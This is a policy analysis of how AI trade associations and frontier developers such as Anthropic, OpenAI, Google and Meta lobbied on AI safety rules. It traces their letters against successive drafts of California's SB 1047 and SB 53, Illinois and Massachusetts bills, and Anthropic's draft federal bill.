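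The questionnaire recorded companies and business associations separately, so someone could use the same data to split the 201 business respondents that Tallberg and colleagues grouped together. This would show whether associations generally wanted laxer rules than companies did, but not whether any association wanted laxer rules than its own members. The answers also predate ChatGPT, and none of the six areas was incident reporting.

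Many researchers now take the shortcut of having a language model read and score position papers. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested this shortcut on 857 submissions from 2020 and 2021. They asked the model Qwen3.5 to rate each text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability (people's ability to understand how a system reached its result). For 348 submissions, they could compare the model's ratings with the respondent's own survey answers on those subjects.

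The model gave almost identical ratings in five separate runs, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its ratings correlated only weakly with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability, where 0 means no linear relationship. When the researchers rewrote the prompt and asked the model to predict the survey answers, the correlations were below 0.17.

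Part of the problem was that the original prompt had the model judge whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. A lobbyist can write three pages about safety to argue that safety duties are unnecessary. A study that scored association letters this way could count detailed opposition as concern, and running the model again would only repeat the error.

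Business associations showed the largest gap between text and survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both measures on a common scale and subtracted each respondent's survey score from its text score. The average difference was +1.00 for 38 business associations, so relative to other respondents they expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers. It was −0.70 for public authorities and close to zero for NGOs. The written results give no corresponding number for companies, so this study doesn't show how associations and companies differ either.

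Batzdorfer and Santagiustina propose that businesses may stress risks in public to appear responsible, though they caution that their data don't reveal motives. But they collected both the survey answers and the texts from the same public portal, so respondents had no obvious reason to be franker in one than in the other. Associations may mention more risks simply because their submissions are longer and more thorough.

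### Comparing a developer with its own associations

None of these studies compares developers' answers to any government consultation with those of their associations, one safety provision at a time. The responses to the US government's 2025 request for views on its AI Action Plan would be well suited to such a comparison.

The closest recent work, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), covers only the developers' side. It compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how governments should regulate them. Such statements help establish what a developer says it wants. But if a developer's statement from autumn 2026 is stricter than its association's filing from 2025, the developer may have changed its mind or been writing for a different audience. Answers to the same consultation largely avoid this problem.

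Incident reporting shows how a researcher could interpret such pairs. The answers in this table are invented.

| Developer's answer | Association's answer | What the pair would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts mandatory reports | Wants voluntary reports | The association is asking for less than this member accepts |
| Wants voluntary reports | Wants voluntary reports | The association is not weakening this member's position |
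| Wants an exemption for itself | Accepts mandatory reports for all | The association is holding a reluctant member to a common rule |
| Does not mention reports | Wants voluntary reports | The developer may agree, disagree or not care |

Even the first pair would not prove dilution, because other members might be more reluctant than this one. The silence in the last row may reflect either the worry about reputation that Toenshoff describes or agreement with the association.

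The form of the consultation can help explain why a developer doesn't mention a topic. If a government asks directly about incident reports and a developer skips the question, it probably did so deliberately. If the developer leaves them out of an open letter about AI policy in general, it may just have had other priorities.

Existing records allow only a partial comparison of associations and companies. In the EU's 2020 consultation, the trade association CCIA objected to strict liability. Tallberg and colleagues also quote a company, the French aerospace group Thales, which complained that the consultation emphasised concerns more than opportunities. Thales sounds as wary of regulation as the associations do, but the quoted passage does not mention liability, so it neither supports nor contradicts CCIA's position.

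In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked about state and local AI laws in an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. According to PYMNTS, industry commenters urged the FCC to interpret the Communications Act as allowing broad preemption of state AI requirements, meaning that federal law would override them. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* also reports that industry groups supported the inquiry. In reply comments published by the California Attorney General (2025), 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the question reached far beyond the FCC's authority.

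The industry groups' support does not show what any frontier developer wanted, because a developer could have made the same request, a narrower one or none. Researchers assembling a matched comparison would miss this request if they searched only consultations on AI safety, even though it could remove state safety laws altogether.

### Why a matching rule does not prove influence

When an agency makes a change that an association asked for, it may have listened to someone else, received new instructions from the White House, or reached the same conclusion on its own. The final text doesn't show which of these happened, just as the final text of SB 53 doesn't show why legislators cut the audits.

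Agencies' explanations of their rules do not reliably show which comments changed the rules. A US agency usually publishes a rule with a preamble, which explains the rule and responds to comments but is not binding. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes in the binding provisions separately from the preamble. About two-thirds of the times that agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

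Associations that measure their influence by how often an agency cites them will therefore overstate it, and so will critics who use the same count as evidence of regulatory capture. Even where the binding text changed in the way a commenter wanted, the agency might have made the change anyway.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, show that proposed rules often change without much prompting. They broke proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and checked which ones the agency revised. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, but also 51.5 percent of the rest. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. An association that chose obligations to complain about at random would see about half of them revised.

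The difference between 69 and 51.5 percent may not be due to the comments either. Contentious rules may attract more comments and also need more rewriting. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Opposition did not predict revision any better than support did. The agency revised 62 percent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68 percent of those with at least one supporter, a gap that was not statistically significant. These figures include minor edits as well as real changes, and they come from environmental rules, so they are only a rough guide to AI rules.

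Associations specialise in legal arguments, which may be especially poor evidence of influence. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive changes succeeded much less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response. An association may still have good reason to raise such objections, because a court that later reviews the rule will look at how the agency dealt with them.

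For AI, there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence in their 40 dockets had any effect, partly because many of the proposals and requests for information had not led to a regulation.

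## What did associations and developers ask for in California, and what did they get?

We can compare what companies and associations asked for with what legislators wrote in two California bills on frontier AI, because both have dated letters and successive drafts. State Senator Scott Wiener authored both bills. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

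SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any model of the time had used. The bill required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, test it before release and hire an outside auditor. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), no other state effort on AI had caused as much controversy.

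SB 53 requires much less. Developers of models above the same computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers to the authorities. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They decide what the framework contains, and the law does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model.

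### Killing SB 1047 or changing it

On 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it opposed SB 1047. It dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction" and argued that the law should deal with people who misuse AI, not with developers. It praised only the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

CalChamber and seven other associations, including CCIA and TechNet, announced their opposition to the bill on 26 March. In their letter, which CCIA (2024) published, they argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. They also went through the bill provision by provision, so legislators could use the letter as a list of possible amendments, but the coalition did not offer to support an amended bill.

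In its June analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 19 organisations as opposed. BSA and California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The listed opponents included associations of land title companies and fuel retailers, but no frontier developer. A company's absence from the list does not necessarily mean it stayed silent, since Meta wrote to Wiener that same month.

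Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of being required to meet testing standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* reports that Meta also objected to liability for what other people do with a developer's technology. This liability mattered particularly to Meta because anyone can download and adapt its Llama models.

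Google and Microsoft also sent letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, although a Reuters story in ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. If the public favoured SB 1047, the companies' decision to object directly counts against Toenshoff's theory that companies hide unpopular demands behind associations.

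On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators made all the changes in an attached list. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) also asked for changes to keep the bill from harming open-source developers.

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". The company said it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign.

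On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness, and it proposed no amendments. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. OpenAI did object to state agencies handling risks from chemical and biological weapons, but no change to the wording of a state law could have met that objection.

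The associations asked for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts. NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other groups accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but complained that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators in a *Floor Alert* that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

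On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other associations repeated this to Newsom. They said they would support a California order or bill the next year if it resembled existing federal initiatives, such as AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

By then Anthropic had told legislators exactly what would win its support, while OpenAI and the CalChamber coalition would accept no version of the bill. This gave Wiener more reason to grant Anthropic's requests than theirs, though a concession to the coalition could still make it easier for other legislators to vote for the bill.

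### What happened to each provision

The table starts from the bill as the privacy committee amended it in June 2024. The coalition's column covers its letters from March to September.

| Provision | Bill in June | CalChamber coalition | Anthropic in July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | State can seek large penalties over inadequate safety plans | Called the safety standards vague or impossible to meet | Limit it to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders possible earlier |
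| New regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Opposed it | Abolish the Division | No Division, but a board and an existing agency share its powers |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | Opposed it | No request | Kept |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, then 30 percent | Called them excessively harsh | Remove criminal penalties | Same percentages, applied to computing cost, and no perjury |
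| Whistleblowers | Broad protection | No objection | Cover fewer subjects and exclude contractors | Request not granted |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Called the duty vague and unsuited to open-source models | Within 15 days | Request not granted |

One of the coalition's objections led to a stricter bill. An early version exempted developers from most duties if they could show, before training, that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. CalChamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this objection and then removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model had to assess its risks. This is a documented link between an association's argument and an amendment, although the amendment was not what the association wanted.

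The August amendments limited enforcement before harm in much the way Anthropic had asked. Anthropic is a likely source of the change, since it wrote that legislators had adopted many of its amendments. But this is the company's own account, and the coalition had been attacking the safety standards and penalties since March. Under the amendments, the state's attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred, which Anthropic thought could lead to overreach.

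It is harder to tell whose objections led legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division. The coalition criticised its "ambiguous and ambitious purview" in March, but in June the privacy committee gave it more power, including over which models the bill covered. Anthropic asked legislators to abolish it in July. The Markup reports that in the same month Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a startup incubator that opposed the bill, that he would be open to this. Legislators abolished the Division in August, but state officials kept the power to revise the bill's scope. Anthropic had wanted officials to be able to narrow the scope but not widen it.

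The evidence for the coalition's influence is better on the shutdown requirement. CalChamber had warned that developers could not release open models if they had to be able to shut down every copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the warning and excluded copies outside the developer's control from the requirement. The committee also mentioned constant worry among open-source developers, so CalChamber was not the only possible influence. The coalition kept attacking the "kill switch" until September.

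Anthropic asked legislators to delete a section that required cloud companies to identify customers who might be training a covered model and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. It did not ask them to drop the developers' own shutdown duty. Anthropic argued that the customer checks duplicated federal rules, while the coalition argued that they violated privacy. Legislators kept the section.

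Both Anthropic and the coalition objected to the threat of perjury charges, and the August amendments removed it. The maximum fines stayed high. A developer that spent $100 million on computing for a model could pay up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Employees influenced the whistleblower rules more than companies did. The privacy committee recommended wider protection in June, soon after current and former OpenAI and Google employees had publicly asked for it. The Markup found that the large technology companies said little about the subject, even in long letters. The associations did not ask for a weaker rule, but Anthropic, which lobbied alone, openly asked for a narrower one. It wanted the rules to cover only false statements about a safety plan and failures to follow it, because it feared that broader wording would encourage leaks of intellectual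 property.

The bill's audit rules also changed, although neither Anthropic nor the associations had asked for this in their letters. Early versions only created an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. In June the committee amended the bill so that, from 2028, developers could not release covered models without a certificate from an accredited auditor. The final text still required developers to undergo audits, but Anthropic understood that they did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Anthropic's July request to abolish the Division may have affected the audit rules indirectly, because abolishing it would have left nobody to accredit auditors.

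### Did Anthropic weaken SB 1047?

Most of Anthropic's requests would have weakened the June text. One commenter in the forum thread *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* found it "particularly concerning" that the company wanted to deter catastrophes through liability instead of having the state decide how to prevent them.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It said state officials with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong practices and make companies stick to them.

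This is a good reason to let companies choose what goes into their safety plans, but it doesn't justify weaker whistleblower protection. If officials cannot judge a plan from outside, they depend more on employees to tell them when it is failing. It also doesn't justify waiting 15 days for an incident report. Anthropic said a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, but legislators could have met that concern by asking for a brief notice first and the details later.

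One of Anthropic's requests was to strengthen the bill by having courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. A developer with a poor plan could then share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Under the June text, the new regulator would only propose jury instructions on this, which the state's Judicial Council could reject. The coalition wanted liability to rest on the user who intended the harm. The August version adopted Anthropic's approach.

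Liability is an imperfect substitute for prevention, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could cause $100 billion of damage. Even if courts always held it liable, it could pay for only a fifth of the damage, so it would have too little financial reason to be careful. Any payment would also come after people had died. Anthropic's approach is more convincing for accidents that a developer could afford to pay for.

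Anthropic also predicted that a narrower bill would win wider support, but the associations still wanted a veto after the August amendments. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems". Legislators had adopted only some of Anthropic's changes, so this did not fully test the prediction. But the coalition objected to California regulating the development of AI at all, which Anthropic's version would also have done.

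### Whose arguments did Newsom accept?

The associations got the veto they wanted, and Newsom's reasons partly matched theirs. Since March the coalition had argued that small models can be more dangerous than large ones and that the law should focus on high-risk uses of AI. Newsom made both points in his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length.

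But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, which CalChamber and the US Chamber of Commerce shared. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also did not accept the claim by NetChoice and its allies that the dangers were entirely theoretical, and wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The match does not prove that the coalition persuaded Newsom. Startup founders, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Newsom later signed SB 53, which raises doubts about how much his stated reasons mattered, because that law applies only to models above a computing threshold and does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. He may have changed his mind, or cared more about how demanding SB 1047 was than his veto message suggests.

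### What changed in SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 partly on a report by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto. Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to write companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

Legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025, shortly before the final vote. The table compares some of the changes with the two letters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote their joint letter after the changes, so it shows what they still wanted.

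| Change in September 2025 | Joint letter from associations | Anthropic's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | $1 million is excessive for a paperwork error, and firms need 60 days to fix violations | Supports penalties but names no amount |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties raised from $100 million to $500 million | Duties should depend on a model's risk, not a developer's size | Supports exemptions for smaller companies |
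| Contractors removed from whistleblower protection | AI needs no whistleblower rules of its own | Supports whistleblower protection and does not mention contractors |
| Assessments of models used internally go to the state in confidence and are no longer public | Reports every three months are unnecessary, and leaks are a danger | Supports confidential summaries |
| Some types of incident count only if they cause actual harm | Developers need more flexibility to investigate | Supports reports within 15 days |

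The cut in the maximum penalty went in the direction the associations wanted. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the new $1 million maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Under the earlier text, a developer just above the $100 million threshold could have paid up to 10 percent. The new maximum applies to each violation, so several violations could cost more. As with the audits that legislators dropped from SB 53, the committee does not say which opponent asked for the cut, and the two letters do not establish it either.

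The change in the revenue threshold went against the associations' stated position. They had argued since 2024 that small developers can build dangerous models, yet legislators responded to the opposition by exempting more developers from the main duties. Either someone else asked for this, or some opponents wanted it but didn't say so in the joint letter. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

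SB 53 also resembles what Anthropic had asked for in its July 2024 letter. As in the letter, companies write their own safety plans, and the state can penalise them for ignoring the plans or making false statements about them. The law also follows the letter in creating no new regulator, giving contractors no whistleblower protection, and allowing developers 15 days to report most incidents. The associations had already complained in July 2025 that the 15-day deadline was too inflexible, so it was not a late concession to them.

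However, SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's proposal on liability for catastrophes. In August 2024 Anthropic had called it essential to give companies a stronger reason to make their plans effective. It warned that with disclosure alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its plan, but not for having a weak one. Anthropic still supported the law, which contains most of what it had asked for to loosen SB 1047 but not the liability meant to compensate.

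None of these documents shows that Wiener took the design from Anthropic. The governor's experts had also recommended transparency and incident reporting, and the veto had shown Wiener that a stricter bill might fail again.

### What the two bills can show

SB 53 drew smaller and milder opposition than SB 1047. The privacy committee listed 21 organisations as opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024 and nine as opponents of SB 53 in September 2025, counting those that would accept an amended bill. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had opposed SB 1047 outright, but said they would drop their opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended it. BSA, which the committee apparently lists as the "Business Software Association", moved from conditional to outright opposition. Meta, which had attacked SB 1047, called SB 53 "a step" towards balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to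 make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

The associations had not necessarily come to favour stricter rules, since an association whose views never changed might reject a demanding bill and bargain over a lighter one. The two bills had the same author and affected many of the same companies, but their contents differed, and by 2025 legislators also had the experts' report and a recent veto to consider. We can't separate these influences with only two bills to compare.

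The comparison gives some evidence against the claim that associations favour weaker rules than their members do. OpenAI, Google and Meta criticised SB 1047 themselves, so the associations that opposed it were not clearly asking for less regulation than most frontier developers wanted. Anthropic was the exception, though it also asked legislators to weaken much of the bill.

An association's letters may not mention every rule it opposes. The CalChamber coalition did not object to the whistleblower rules in 2024, when it was trying to stop the whole bill. In 2025, when CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were bargaining over a bill that was likely to pass, they argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that AI needed no special rules. The coalition's silence in 2024 was probably not approval, and the same may be true of its silence about SB 1047's audits.

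## Do individual developers push for stricter rules than their associations?

Anthropic asked for stricter rules than its main rivals did in several disputes in 2026, but other developers did not do so consistently. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Google opposed outside evaluations that Anthropic wanted, and they did so in their own names rather than through an association. In Congress, Anthropic itself circulated a draft bill that safety advocates considered weaker than one already before the House.

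### Illinois and New York

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes caused by AI. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that a developer would not have been liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing it.

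SB 3444 was weaker than ordinary liability law, even though it added a duty. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer released a model that helped criminals cause $2 billion of damage. Victims could ordinarily sue the developer for negligence, but under the bill they would get nothing from the developer. If the damage were $900 million, the developer would still be liable, so the bill would protect developers only in the most damaging cases.

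Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability, as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, set up a system for reporting incidents, and make them liable for serious harm to children. Its opposition to SB 3444 fits the case for liability it made in California in 2024.

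Illinois enacted SB 315 as its frontier AI law. In a July 2026 note, the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which start in 2028. By August, OpenAI was recommending the law to other states. In four months, it had gone from supporting a bill with an unenforceable safety plan to endorsing a law with audits. But this doesn't show that OpenAI asked for the audits while Illinois was writing the law. A company can come to prefer a rule once it has to comply with it, particularly when another state is considering a stricter one.

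New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a financial news site, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is stricter than the 15 days that Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for safety, had requested in California.

It is harder to say who sought which changes to the RAISE Act. An OpenAI spokesperson told Munis that the company had collaborated with legislators in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties. The statement includes no specific provision or date, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. Tracing the changes in New York would require dated letters and successive drafts, like those for California.

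### What Massachusetts would require

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added rules for frontier developers to an economic development bill. The text of the amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), sets a limit of 120 days between outside evaluations, or about three evaluations a year. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, also gives the interval as 120 days, while The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* gives it as four months. Developers would also have to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, update those reports at least every 180 days, and hire an auditor once a year.

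The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law, including its duty to have a safety framework. The evaluator would judge how dangerous the models are. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would have to publish a report stating whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. A developer with a weak safety plan could pass an audit by following the plan, but an evaluator could expose the weakness.

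Ryan reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred the Illinois model. Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared.

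The evaluation clause does not directly support that warning, because it does not require developers to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model. The state also could not use the findings to halt AI development. But evaluations would take up safety staff's time, and a developer might postpone a release to avoid a critical report shortly afterwards. Whether that delay would do more harm than good depends on the model, since a system that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

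Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, so developers could not be sure what results would count as compliance, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting. Meta had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 two years earlier. The objection has some force. Evaluations could start in January 2027, but the state's attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to write standards for evaluators, and those standards would cover their qualifications, not which tests they should run. However, evaluators would have to publish their methods, and states may never get good standards if they wait for them before requiring evaluations.

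OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the Massachusetts bill on 18 and 19 August to ask them to copy Illinois. It later said that it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. As of 6 December the two chambers had not agreed on a final bill. The House version, which passed 148 to 2, had no frontier AI rules, and the session ends on 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Opponents of the evaluations can therefore block them without winning a vote if the House holds out or the negotiators run out of time.

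These disputes show that developers disagree with one another, but we would need letters from TechNet, ITI or BSA on the same clauses to see whether those associations wanted weaker rules than their members. TechNet has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as members. If it averaged their views on the Massachusetts evaluations, as Toenshoff's theory suggests, its position would be weaker than Anthropic's but stricter than OpenAI's.

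### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wrote that if frontier models did not meet high safety standards, "their release should be blocked or reversed".

Anthropic then gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that set a much higher bar for blocking a model. Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model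 escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported also lets developers pay evaluators if no other funding is available, so the draft was not unusual in allowing this. An evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to please the company that hired it, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. It therefore matters who can become an evaluator, and the proposals differed on this.

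| | Massachusetts Senate bill | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Outside auditors and evaluators | Independent auditors | Independent evaluators |
| Who decides whether they are qualified | Attorney general writes standards and explores licensing | Standards and licensing | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Effect on state frontier AI laws | None | Overrides state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

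Critics used the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, as their main baseline. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. The bill grew out of a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June. A safety group had criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

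### Was it weaker than the FRONTIER Act?

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock said this would make them compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later for evaluators or models. With state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules, although Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly.

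Hashim's other main objection concerns the power to block a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, making a case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Commerce would presumably centre its case on that harm, so a court would hardly ignore it, but the text would still give extra weight to the harms of a block.

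The standard of proof could matter more than the list of harms. Suppose blocking a model for a week costs $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. Blocking the model is worthwhile if the delay would avert a catastrophe that has more than a 2 percent chance of happening. A court that required proof that a catastrophe was likely would refuse to block models in many cases where blocking them made sense.

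Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked what it would look like as a bill, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that the power to block a model needs protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace dangers. But he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

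Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answered that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary order before the company has a chance to respond. Because a frontier model could do permanent damage, Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take it down first and argue the case afterwards.

Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion by pointing out that they came from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to review them. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because California uses these figures to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene at all.

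Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption needed work. Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The draft already left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and it preserved ordinary liability law. Hashim acknowledged that the draft's provisions on company security, models escaping containment, and the automation of AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

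Whether Anthropic's draft would have strengthened or diluted safety rules depends on what it is compared with. Regular evaluations are a clear gain over a country where no frontier developer has to let anyone inspect its models. But by October states had already passed frontier laws, and Massachusetts was considering evaluations with official standards for the evaluators. If Hashim is right about the reach of the draft's preemption clause, the clause would probably have overridden the Massachusetts rules that Anthropic was supporting at the time.

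In a post in early December, Amodei said that Anthropic had made mistakes with the draft. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says he conceded that the document should not have looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. Amodei denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation and said it had previously sought the strongest rules that were politically achievable. He said the company would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

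Most of this list came from an essay published the previous month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay also proposed rules on the pace of frontier development, which made it considerably stricter than the October draft. A comparison of Anthropic with the rest of the industry would therefore give different results depending on which document was taken as Anthropic's position.

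### CCIA's case for one rulebook

CCIA argues for a single national standard on the grounds that complying with every state's rules is costly for companies that sell AI nationwide, and slows the technology's spread and the resulting economic growth. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in additional tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Wagener also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law.

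Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Even if Wagener's total were right, it would not isolate the cost of frontier safety rules or measure the harm they prevent.

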